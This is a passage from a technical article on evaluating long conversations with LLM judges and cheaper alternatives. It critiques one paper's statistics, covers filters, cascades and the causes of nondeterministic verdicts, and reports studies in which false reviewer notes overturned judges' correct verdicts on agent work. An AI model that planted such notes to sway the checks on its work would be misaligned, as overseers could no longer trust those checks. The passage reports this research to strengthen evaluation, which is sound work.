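| Numbers | 47 | 71 | 49 |
| Antonyms | 59 | 77 | 53 |
| Negation | 62 | 89 | 41 |
| Drift (two scenarios) | 64 and 70 | 80 and 82 | – |
| Mean | 60.4 | 79.8 | – |

SKG-Eval's lead is unsurprising, since the test contains exactly the errors its rules describe. The last column is more informative about contradictions in real conversations, many of which won't match any rule. Without the relevant detector, SKG-Eval is about as good as GPT-4o on numbers, somewhat worse on antonyms and much worse on negation.

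The GPT-4o judge also had a different task, because its prompt asked for an overall quality rating and mentioned contradictions only as one reason for a low score. Shil and Samui do not explain how they turned that rating into a yes-or-no verdict on contradiction. GPT-5, given the full dialogue, did much better in the test by Lewis and colleagues, but that test used different dialogues.

The number of test cases is also unclear. With a single planted contradiction, the F1 score can be 100%, 67%, 50% and so on, depending on the number of false alarms, but never 71%, so the scores must combine several conversations or runs per scenario. Under the stated rules, the program also skips the node "I", so it could find the conflict about the dogs only if the extractor gave the speaker another name.

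The sixth scenario tests whether SKG-Eval accepts a change that the user requested. Shil and Samui say the filter for such changes helped make their results possible, but they publish no measurement of its effect. The table of F1 scores has no column for this scenario, and none of the ablations removes the filter.

### The ranking of six models

In another test, six language models held the SKG-Probe conversations. SKG-Eval and an unnamed LLM judge each scored the results, and Shil and Samui compared the two rankings with a human ranking.

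| Model, in human order | SKG-Eval | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.766 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.756 | 0.954 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.742 | 0.971 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.741 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.734 | 0.962 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.709 | 0.951 |

They report a Kendall correlation with the human ranking of 1.00 for SKG-Eval and 0.73 for the judge. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Six models make 15 pairs. The judge's listed scores agree with the human order on 10 of them and disagree on 5, so the correlation is

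(10 − 5) / 15 = 0.33

A correlation of 0.73 would require 13 agreements and 2 disagreements. Either the scores or the correlation must be wrong. If the scores are right, the judge did worse than reported, and a random ranking would match the human order at least as well about 23% of the time.

The error doesn't favour SKG-Eval, but its perfect ranking is also fragile. Its scores for the third and fourth models differed by only 0.001, and the models generated their replies with some randomness (at temperature 0.7), so another run could easily have swapped the two.

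Shil and Samui interpret the judge's higher scores as a sign that it overlooks gradual decline. That may be partly true, but they also report that several models had nearly perfect coherence scores, meaning SKG-Eval found few contradictions. The rest of its score relies heavily on cosine similarities, which seldom come close to 1 even for a good reply. The same sound conversation could therefore get 0.77 from SKG-Eval and 0.99 from a judge.

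### How long were the conversations?

Stored state should help most in long conversations, so the most relevant accuracy test groups MultiChallenge conversations by length. Shil and Samui use groups of 2–5, 6–10, 11–20, 21–30, and 31 or more turns. They report that the other scorers become less accurate as conversations grow, while SKG-Eval's accuracy stays about the same.

But no MultiChallenge conversation has more than 10 turns. According to Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, the average is 5 turns and 1,232 words. Even if each user message and reply counted as a separate turn, the maximum would be about 20, so the two groups for the longest conversations would still be empty.

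The longer conversations must therefore have come from somewhere else. Shil and Samui might have added user messages to the originals, but they say they used the benchmark's own messages, which would leave the number of turns unchanged. Until they explain this, their results are evidence about conversations of up to about 10 turns, which a judge can reread in full cheaply.

### Taking the cost table apart

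Shil and Samui measured cost, speed and run-to-run variation over 1,000 turns:

| Scorer | Total cost | Seconds per turn | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with history | $27.10 | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| DeepEval with GPT-4o | $18.40 | 1.10 | 0.04 |
| LLM-Eval | $13.20 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, latest turn only | $12.40 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| SKG-Eval | $0.71 | 0.31 | "deterministic" |

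SKG-Eval is about 38 times cheaper than the GPT-4o judge with history. That factor has two parts:

27.10 / 0.71 = (27.10 / 12.40) × (12.40 / 0.71) ≈ 2.2 × 17.5

The 2.2 figure is the cost of including the history, since both judges in that comparison use GPT-4o. The 17.5 figure is the difference between SKG-Eval and a GPT-4o judge that reads only the latest turn. Neither rereads the conversation, so avoiding rereading can't explain any of that difference.

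Most of the saving probably comes from the price of the models. OpenAI lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenRouter's *NVIDIA* page lists SKG-Eval's extractor at $0.06 and $0.24, about 42 times cheaper for both. If the judge with history had used the same number of tokens on the extractor's model, it would have cost about $0.65, slightly less than SKG-Eval's $0.71. That model might have been a much worse judge, but the cost table can't show that stored state saved any money.

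The dollar amounts are also surprisingly high. At GPT-4o's price, $12.40 pays for about 5,000 input tokens per turn. An average MultiChallenge turn has about 330 tokens, the judge's instructions add roughly 100, and its answer is a single digit. Much longer replies or repeated calls could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't give token counts.

If both methods use the extractor's model without caching, a graph should become cheaper than a judge at roughly nine turns and cost about a tenth as much at 100. This estimate assumes that each turn has 500 tokens and that the extractor reads 400 tokens of instructions and writes 400 tokens of triples per turn. At the listed prices, one output token costs as much as four input tokens, so the extractor costs the equivalent of 2,500 input tokens per turn. A judge that rereads the conversation after each turn, with 100 tokens of instructions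 and a one-digit answer, costs an average of about 1,600 per turn over a 5-turn conversation and 25,350 per turn over a 100-turn conversation.

Prompt caching removes most of that advantage. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the judge's total for 100 turns falls from about 2.5 million to 299,000 token-equivalents. The graph's total falls only from 250,000 to 214,000, because three-quarters of that is the extractor's output, which caching doesn't make cheaper. The judge then costs 1.4 times as much as the graph, or 2.1 times if it also writes 400 tokens of reasoning per verdict. For a cheap model at this length, accuracy matters more than cost when choosing between the two methods.

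The last column of the cost table also needs care because SKG-Eval is deterministic only if the extractor returns the same triples each time, and Shil and Samui don't state the scale of the GPT-4o judges' deviations. If they are on the 0-to-1 scale of the model ranking, a deviation of 0.04 is almost as large as the gap between the highest and lowest judge scores in that test (0.043), although averaging over conversations would reduce the variation.

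### The missing experiment

None of the published runs uses one language model for both methods. The simplest experiment that would separate the effects has four arms:

| | Judge with full history | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Not tested | Tested |
| GPT-4o or a newer model | GPT-4o tested | Not tested |

The two tested cells differ in both model and method, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. That would require comparing cells in the same row, which share a model, or in the same column, which share a method.

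The missing Nemotron judge is the more important of the two. If it agreed with human ratings about as well as SKG-Eval does, there would be little reason to build a graph for short conversations. If it did much worse, there would be a strong case for using SKG-Eval, because the graph would let a cheap model match or beat an expensive one. Using a stronger model as the extractor would show how much accuracy SKG-Eval loses because of poor triples.

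The conversations should include groups of about 10, 30 and 100 turns, with real contradictions at varying distances. Both methods should have the same reference answers, or none, and the judge should be allowed to reason. The annotators' criteria should not come from either method. Publishing the input, cached and output tokens for each arm would let others recalculate the cost when prices change.

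### Known limitations and follow-up work

Shil and Samui report that most of the errors they observed began with the extractor, but they do not give error rates. They acknowledge that their list of antonyms, which is written by hand, may not cover technical subjects, and that the method can miss implicit contradictions and raise false alarms about drift.

The SKG-Eval paper says the code, the probe and the evaluation settings will be released once it is accepted. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public code, independent replication or comparison with a judge newer than GPT-4o. Anyone running the missing experiment would therefore have to rebuild SKG-Eval from the paper and decide what to do where its rules and examples disagree.

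## What else can be carried forward from turn to turn?

Shil and Samui store facts in a graph, but a scorer can instead carry forward its last verdict, embeddings of earlier turns, or the internal state of a small network that reads the turns in order. The verdict is the easiest of these to store, but it retains the least of what the speakers said.

### The last verdict plus the new text

In this method, the judge reads its instructions, a short summary of its previous verdict, and the new turn. With 100-token summaries and cached instructions (r = 0.1), the input for the 100-turn example comes to 70,800 token-equivalents, compared with 308,400 for cached full-prefix judging.

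Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, uses the method to check the actions of AI agents, such as shell commands, before the agents carry them out. Fixed rules handle the clear cases and an LLM judge handles the ambiguous ones. Because the judge also needs the context of the session, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, the program chooses between three routes:

- **Exact match.** The program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the context and the proposed action. If it matches a stored request that has not expired, the program returns the stored verdict without calling the judge.
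- **Incremental.** Otherwise, the program splits the context into blocks at paragraph boundaries, hashes each block, and compares the hashes with those of the previous request. If less than 20% has changed and all the changes are at the end, the judge gets only the new text and a summary of the previous verdict, which the prompt tells it not to analyse again.
- **Full.** If more has changed, or the changes are scattered, the judge rereads everything.

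Yang tested the routing on 100 synthetic sessions of 50 turns. Each session began with about 6,250 tokens and grew by 125 to 750 tokens a turn, with a 10% chance per turn of an edit in the middle. The program used the incremental route for 88.6% of evaluations and the full route for the rest. No request matched an earlier one exactly, because every turn added new text. The median number of tokens per session fell from about 750,000 to 96,000.

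These figures are estimated from character counts because the test never called a model. The test measured how often the program would take each route, but not whether the incremental verdicts would match those of a judge that rereads the session. The comparison also assumes that the alternative has no prompt caching. At r = 0.1, caching alone would reduce the 750,000 tokens to the equivalent of roughly 130,000, even if each edit made the provider reprocess half of the text.

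The routing rule also works differently for chats. Each session had only about six full readings, mostly on the first call and after edits. A chat transcript normally grows only at the end, and if all turns have the same length, then from turn 6 onwards each new turn makes up less than 20% of the text. From that point the judge would never reread the conversation, and every verdict would depend on the one before.

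### How a wrong verdict persists

A short summary loses details such as the 30-day return period. It also carries forward any mistakes the judge has made, and the prompt no longer contains the text the judge would need to correct them.

Judges also tend to stay close to a verdict that is already in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a randomly chosen earlier score below 4. This lowered the average score that seven of the models gave, by up to 0.7 points.

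They also used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, each labelled by a person. The original classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it labelled the messages without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. On messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, adding a wrong label to the prompt changed 10.2% of GPT-4.1's correct answers to that label.

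If every later call had the same independent chance of correcting an error, 30% of wrong labels would remain uncorrected after ten calls with the old label in the prompt, compared with 9% without it. Both figures are probably too low, since a judge that misreads a message once is likely to misread it again. But an incremental judge gets new text in each call, which may sometimes expose the mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test that case.

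A warning to disregard earlier labels eliminated the average loss of accuracy on the compliance messages. But a similar warning did not reduce the effect on GPT-4.1's numerical scores for the one text tested. An incremental judge can't follow such a warning, because the previous verdict is its only record of the earlier turns.

A better solution is for the judge to reread the whole conversation at fixed intervals, without the old verdict in the prompt. With a full reading every ten turns and incremental calls in between, the 100-turn example costs about 138,000 token-equivalents, less than half the cost of cached full-prefix judging, provided the transcript stays cached between full readings. A wrong verdict then lasts at most nine turns before the judge can correct it with a fresh reading. The developer can also record how often the fresh verdict differs from the stored one, which would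 measure the loss of accuracy that Yang's test leaves out.

### Embeddings and small classifiers

Customer-service agents often have dozens of policies, only some of which apply at any moment. With 36 airline policies, asking a judge about each separately takes 36 calls and about 69,000 prompt tokens per user turn. *Signals and Queries* (Marcovitz, 2026) replaces these calls with one embedding call and 37 microseconds of computation.

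The method uses a language model only during preparation. For each policy, the model writes ten user messages that should activate it and ten near misses. If the policy covers cancellations, a request to cancel next week's flight should activate it, while a request to move the flight to Thursday is a near miss. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and a constant b that separate the embeddings of the two groups.

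During a conversation, the program applies these weights to the embedding of each user message (q_1 to q_t) and to an embedding of the whole conversation so far (q_all). It keeps the highest result:

z_t = max(w · q_all, w · q_1, …, w · q_t) + b

The policy counts as relevant if z_t exceeds a threshold. The stored state consists of the embeddings of earlier user messages, so the program never has to process those messages separately again.

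However, the program has to recompute q_all every turn, so the embedding model still rereads the conversation and its total input grows quadratically. Embedding a token is much cheaper than judging it, though. Leaving out q_all makes the growth linear and seems to reduce accuracy very little. At 90% recall, precision stayed at 32% with Google's embedding model and fell from 34% to 33% with OpenAI's.

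Marcovitz tested the method on 254 conversation prefixes, using a Gemini judge's labels as the reference. With Google's embeddings, the filter selected 93% of the relevant policies (recall), and 32% of the policies it selected were relevant (precision). The judge has perfect precision by definition, because its own labels are the reference. Nobody checked those labels against human ones, and a classifier that imitates the judge will also learn its mistakes.

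The classifiers were only slightly better than a threshold on cosine similarity, which had 31% precision at similar recall. Marcovitz gained more by taking the examples from real conversations in the benchmark instead of having a model invent them, which raised precision on the remaining conversations from 33.9% to 43.5%. Almost all the improvement came from the near misses.

The filter also selects more and more policies as a long conversation changes topic, because the program takes the maximum over all user messages, so a policy that has once become relevant stays relevant. A developer would need a rule for dropping old policies. The test conversations were too short to show how much this matters.

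### What a cascade saves

Signals and Queries decides which policies apply, but not whether the agent's reply follows them. It is therefore most useful as a first filter, with a judge checking only what the filter passes. This arrangement is a cascade. If the filter costs f per turn, each judge call costs J, there are N possible checks, and the filter passes a share s of them, the expected cost per turn is

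f + sNJ

According to Marcovitz, the filter removes at least 30% of the policies, so s is at most 0.7. At s = 0.7, the judge needs about 25 calls and 48,300 tokens per turn instead of 36 and 69,000. The filter is about 100,000 times cheaper than the judge, but the whole cascade saves only 30% at that value of s.

The value of s depends on the filter's recall R, its precision P, and the share π of checks that are actually needed:

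s = πR / P

A filter can also decide after each turn whether to call a full-prefix judge. Suppose 5% of turns contain a failure and the filter has 90% recall and 30% precision. It then passes 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.3, or 15% of turns, to the judge. This reduces the judge's expected input, though it still grows quadratically with the number of turns. In the 100-turn example, it falls from 2,625,000 to about 394,000 tokens without caching. With caching at r = 0.1, it falls from 308,400 to about 83,000 token-equivalents, again provided the cached prefix is still available at the next call.

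Failures that the filter misses never reach the judge. If the judge catches 80% of the failures it receives, and its errors are independent of the filter's, the cascade catches 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of all failures. But the cascade raises fewer false alarms. This filter would pass about 11% of sound turns, so a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate per call would wrongly flag about 10% of sound 100-turn conversations, compared with 63% if it ran after every turn. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the judge may be more likely to wrongly flag the sound turns that the filter passes.

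For the shop chat, an embedding filter should match on topic, since it would miss the changed number. Turn 5 is about returns, which is reason enough to have the judge read the whole conversation.

The judge's prompt should not mention that the filter flagged the turn. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could inspect files, run code and query databases to check an agent's work. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and the task, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In most of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note.

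A filter's flag might have less influence than an expert's opinion. In a related test, Brown and colleagues found that notes attributed to an earlier LLM judge had the smallest effect, though still a substantial one. But on four of the five datasets, false notes reporting a failure did more damage than false notes reporting a success, and a flag usually suggests a failure.

Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Leaving the flag out avoids the problem. A developer should also send the judge a small random sample of unflagged turns, in the same format, to estimate how many failures the filter misses.

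### Learned sequence models

An embedding filter scores each message separately, so it can't learn that a harmless-looking step is a mistake because of what came before. A recurrent network can, at least in principle. It keeps a list of numbers h with a fixed length and updates it after each turn:

h_t = g(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is the embedding of turn t, and training determines the function g. The list never grows, so the hundredth turn takes no more computation than the first.

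*StepFinder* uses an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to find the decisive error in the Who&When logs. A small Qwen embedding model first converts each step's text and agent name into embeddings. Two LSTM layers process the steps forwards and backwards. An attention layer then compares every step with every other, giving extra weight to pairs by similar agents, and a small network scores the steps. The program adds to the score where the LSTM's state changes abruptly, slightly favours early steps, and chooses the step with the highest total.

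The training data consisted of 4,168 failed runs, most of which a language model had rewritten to contain a different, known error. The table compares the accuracy and running time with those of GPT-4o judges that did not have the task's correct answer.

| Method | Correct step, short logs | Seconds per log | Correct step, hand-crafted logs | Seconds per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one pass | 11.9% | 2.92 | 2.9% | 3.92 |
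| GPT-4o, step by step | 14.0% | 26.18 | 7.5% | 35.49 |
| GPT-4o, binary search | 15.6% | 5.41 | 6.3% | 6.92 |
| *StepFinder* | 29.6% | 0.61 | 23.0% | 3.56 |

The network is much more accurate than GPT-4o, but newer judges have caught up. Over all 184 logs, its accuracy works out to about 27.5%, almost the same as GLM-5.2's when Deng and colleagues had it judge step by step. GPT-5.5 reached 45.2% on the short logs. On the hand-crafted logs, the network is also only slightly faster than one pass with GPT-4o, because the embedding model still has to process about 19,000 tokens per log.

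It may be more useful for producing a shortlist. On the hand-crafted logs, its top three steps included the right one 30.5% of the time, compared with about 13% for three random guesses. On the short logs, they included it 60.3% of the time, but three random guesses would succeed about half the time.

The published network can't monitor a live conversation because it reads the log backwards as well as forwards. When the developers replaced the two-way LSTM with a one-way version, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 25.9% on the short logs and from 23.0% to 9.2% on the hand-crafted ones. Even that version still used later steps through its attention layer, so a live version might do worse. The network also outputs a step even when the run succeeded, so a live monitor would need a separate way to decide whether anything had gone wrong.

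### Distilled evaluators

The dialogue evaluator that Tang and colleagues trained to replace a panel of five judges stores nothing between turns. An 8-billion-parameter language model supplies the embedding of the dialogue. Only the small network that turns it into a score f is trained, on about 11,000 pairs of dialogues that the five judges had compared. The probability that dialogue B is better than dialogue A is

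Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the uncertainty in each dialogue's quality. Training also estimates how reliable each judge is, so that the better judges have more influence.

The evaluator takes 0.10 seconds per dialogue, compared with 0.37–0.57 seconds for four general-purpose models of similar size prompted as judges. It is faster because it does not generate any text. On MT-Bench, its scores correlated at 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for the best of the four smaller models.

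A cheaper model lowers the cost of each call, but the total cost of scoring every prefix still grows quadratically with conversation length. If a model costs a tenth as much per token, the same budget covers conversations only about 3.2 times (√10) as long.

A scoring network that uses the last token's representation might be able to produce a score at the end of every turn in a single pass, instead of rereading the transcript each time, because later text does not change a token's representation in the underlying Llama model. But the network learned to score complete dialogues of only 2 to 10 turns, so a developer would first have to test it on long, unfinished ones.

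The table compares what the methods in this section keep, what they reread and which failures they are likely to miss.

| Method | Stores between turns | Rereads | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous verdict plus new text | A short summary | Nothing, except at scheduled full readings | Conflicts with details that the summary omits, and its own earlier mistakes |
| Embeddings and small classifiers | One embedding per user message | Nothing, or the whole chat if it also embeds the full conversation | Changed numbers, and situations unlike the training examples |
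| Filter followed by a full-prefix judge | The filter's state and the transcript | The whole chat, but only after flagged turns | Any failure that the filter does not flag |
| One-way recurrent network | A list of numbers with a fixed length | Nothing | Exact details that the list did not retain |
| *StepFinder* | Nothing, since it runs after the failure | The whole log, once | Failures still in progress |
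| Distilled evaluator | Nothing | The whole chat in every call | Problems that its judges overlooked, and possibly failures in long chats |

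## Why does the same judge give different answers to the same prompt?

A judge can answer the same prompt differently because it chooses tokens at random, because the server's rounding errors differ from call to call, or because the provider has changed the model or the software that runs it. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice but not the rounding differences. A 2026 study repeated calls at temperature 0 to judges that compared two answers. The verdicts differed in 0.13% to 9.7% of pairs of identical calls, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

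### Random sampling

To produce a token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here T is the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose a judge is about to write its score. The token "4" has a logit of 2.0, "5" has a logit of 1.5, and all other tokens are negligible. At T = 1, the judge writes "4" 62% of the time, so two calls disagree 47% of the time. At T = 0.5, it writes "4" 73% of the time, and two calls disagree 39% of the time. As T approaches 0, the probability of "4" approaches 100%. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting the software skips the draw and takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

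A pseudo-random number generator makes the draws. Its output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same tokens if the probabilities are also the same. But Hydari and Iqbal's *The Token Not Taken* (2026) warns that a seed usually can't remove differences that arise in a provider's servers. If rounding moves the probability of "4" from 62.2% to 62.5%, about 0.3% of seeds will produce a different score.

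Lowering the temperature usually makes judges more consistent. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a reply's scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Each reply's average score was about equally good for ranking the replies at all three temperatures, so a higher temperature mainly made individual scores less reliable.

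In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers many times. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the remaining differences may reflect a preference for an answer because of its position in the prompt.

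A more consistent judge is not always more accurate. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, had judges score 900 short conversations between maths students and an AI assistant. GPT-5.4 Nano's agreement with human raters was κ = 0.56 at temperature 0 and 0.75 at temperature 1. For the larger GPT-5.4, temperature made almost no difference. Developers should therefore check accuracy before choosing temperature 0 for consistency.

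### Why the order of an addition matters

Greedy decoding would be repeatable if the logits were always the same, but rounding makes them vary. Computers store most non-integers as floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition can therefore round the result, so the total can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1000. If it adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 1000 and 8. Their sum is 1008, which rounds to 1010. The exact answer is 1012.

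Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078125. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 doesn't change it. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

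### How server load changes a token

If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers. A GPU has many cores working at once, which may finish in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that this is mostly not why answers vary. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. Generating text with a language model normally involves no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first.

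But a customer controls only one of those requests. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other requests arrive at about the same time. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, adapt to the batch size. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole sum. When it is small, working that way would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial results. In the three-digit example, splitting the sum would change the total from 1000 to 1010.

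Server load affects the batch size, which affects the order of the additions and the last digits of the logits. The most probable token usually stays the same, but if two tokens are almost tied, their order can switch, and the model then continues from different text. The content of other customers' requests does not leak into the output.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have diverged later.

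Batch-invariant kernels solve this problem by adding the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fixed order is slower because the kernels can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with batch-invariant kernels, about 62% longer. An earlier version of the kernels took 55 seconds.

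### How caching can alter a result

Prompt caching saves much of the cost of full-prefix judging, but it can change the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a 128-token prompt whose first 80 tokens are already in the cache. Suppose the attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. Without a cache, it processes four full blocks. If it handles cached and new tokens separately, it splits the 80 cached tokens into blocks of 32, 32 and 16, and the 48 new ones into 32 and 16. It then combines five partial results instead of four, so the rounding can differ.

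A judge call whose prefix is cached could therefore give a different score from an identical call made after the cache entry has expired. The software can prevent this by adding the new keys and values to the cache before it computes attention, so that the kernel always processes the same four blocks. Customers of a commercial provider usually can't tell whether its software does this.

Long prompts can cause a similar problem even without caching. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, also from September 2025, describes a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time and receives two 6,000-token prompts. It processes the whole first prompt together with the first 2,192 tokens of the second, so where it cuts the second prompt depends on the length of another user's prompt. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, avoids this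 in its deterministic mode by cutting prompts only at multiples of a fixed length.

One of the LMSYS tests resembled full-prefix judging because its prompts were prefixes of different lengths from the same long text. In 50 trials with the standard software, the 2,048-token prefix produced 10 to 18 different outputs, depending on the attention kernel. The 4,097-token prefix produced only one or two, so longer prefixes are not always less stable. In deterministic mode, each prefix produced the same output in every trial.

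### What deterministic serving software covers

SGLang has had a deterministic mode since version 0.5.3. According to LMSYS, it was 34% slower on average than the normal mode with the two faster attention kernels and 45–55% slower with a third kernel. The mode also works above temperature 0. For each candidate token, SGLang uses the seed to compute a number u between 0 and 1, divides the token's logit by the temperature, and adds −ln(−ln u). It then picks the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, this selects tokens with the usual softmax probabilities, but the same prompt and seed always give the same token. A developer can therefore keep the accuracy Frohn found at temperature 1 and still get repeatable results.

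At its release, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Many of the largest open models have this design. Such models can be made reproducible, since the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model in the Feynman experiment also has this design.

SGLang's mode also covered only one or two GPUs. Large models often need more, and the GPUs usually share the work by each computing part of every sum. Changing the number of GPUs then changes how the partial sums are grouped. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method that adds the partial sums in a fixed tree-shaped order, both within and between GPUs. The method works in vLLM, another widely used open-source serving program, and gives identical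 results for any number of GPUs.

Higher precision is another option. It makes differences rare, while batch-invariant kernels remove those caused by batching altogether. Yuan and colleagues ran models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes, always with greedy decoding. With one small reasoning model and a set of maths problems, over 90% of problems got different answers across the 12 configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so they also tested a hybrid that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

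### When rounding changes a verdict

Most rounding differences have no effect on the verdict. If only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by d, the first token's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and a small change δ in d changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ = 0.05, a probability of 50% becomes 51.2%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.05%.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on four types of processor, running each prompt 50 times alongside a varying mix of other prompts. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8.

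At temperature 0, even a probability in that range usually produces the same score each time. If "4" has a probability of 70% and "5" has 30%, their logits differ by 0.85, so a change of 0.05 can't reverse their order. A judge that outputs only a score will therefore change it only when two scores are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie in BF16, where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

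Written reasoning gives the judge many more chances to reach a near tie. If each token had a 0.01% chance of changing, a one-token verdict would change about once in 10,000 calls, but 1,000 tokens of reasoning would diverge somewhere in about 9.5% of calls. Many of those differences would be harmless changes of wording, but others could change the judge's argument. For example, the judge might check the return period in turn 2 in one call but not in another.

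Yuan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On a set of competition maths problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.2 percentage points for a small reasoning model and 1.7 for a non-reasoning model of similar size. The reasoning model's answers also varied more in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for the non-reasoning model. But removing the reasoning to make a judge more consistent could make it less accurate. In Frohn's test, a low level of reasoning raised GPT-5.4's agreement with human raters from 0.70 to 0.76, although it made the two smaller GPT models slightly worse.

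Fu and colleagues suggest estimating the risk of a different answer from the token probabilities of a single run instead of repeating the call. This should work fairly well for a judge that outputs only a score. For a judge that reasons first, the developer would have to examine the token probabilities throughout the reasoning, because by the time the judge writes "4", that token may have a probability of 99% even if a near tie 500 tokens earlier could have led to a "2".

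### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) made ten identical calls to the judge for every item on three benchmarks, with temperature 0 and a fixed model version. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared an answer from one of ten models with a reference answer. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer separately. There, a flip means a change in which of two models scored higher on a question, or in whether they tied. The table gives the chance that two runs disagreed.

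| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

Verdicts changed between runs on only a minority of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed roughly 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each verdict were a coin toss.

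These rates may be too low because the cloud service could sometimes have returned a saved answer instead of running the judge again. That could also explain part of Haiku's lead. Ayyagari used only Google's cloud platform and did not isolate the causes, so the table does not show how many flips came from changing batch sizes.

If similar rates applied to full-prefix judging, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro over a 100-turn conversation would disagree on about five turns. Two runs of Haiku would disagree on about one turn in every eight such conversations. But Ayyagari tested only single turns, and a long transcript could make the judge either more or less consistent.

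Missing context seems to make judges less consistent. Ayyagari also had the judges score the second turns of MT-Bench without showing them the first turns. Gemini's scores for these replies varied about twice as much between runs as its scores for first turns, and the other judges showed the same pattern. Second-turn questions may also be harder to score for other reasons, but judging each reply alone risks making the scores less consistent.

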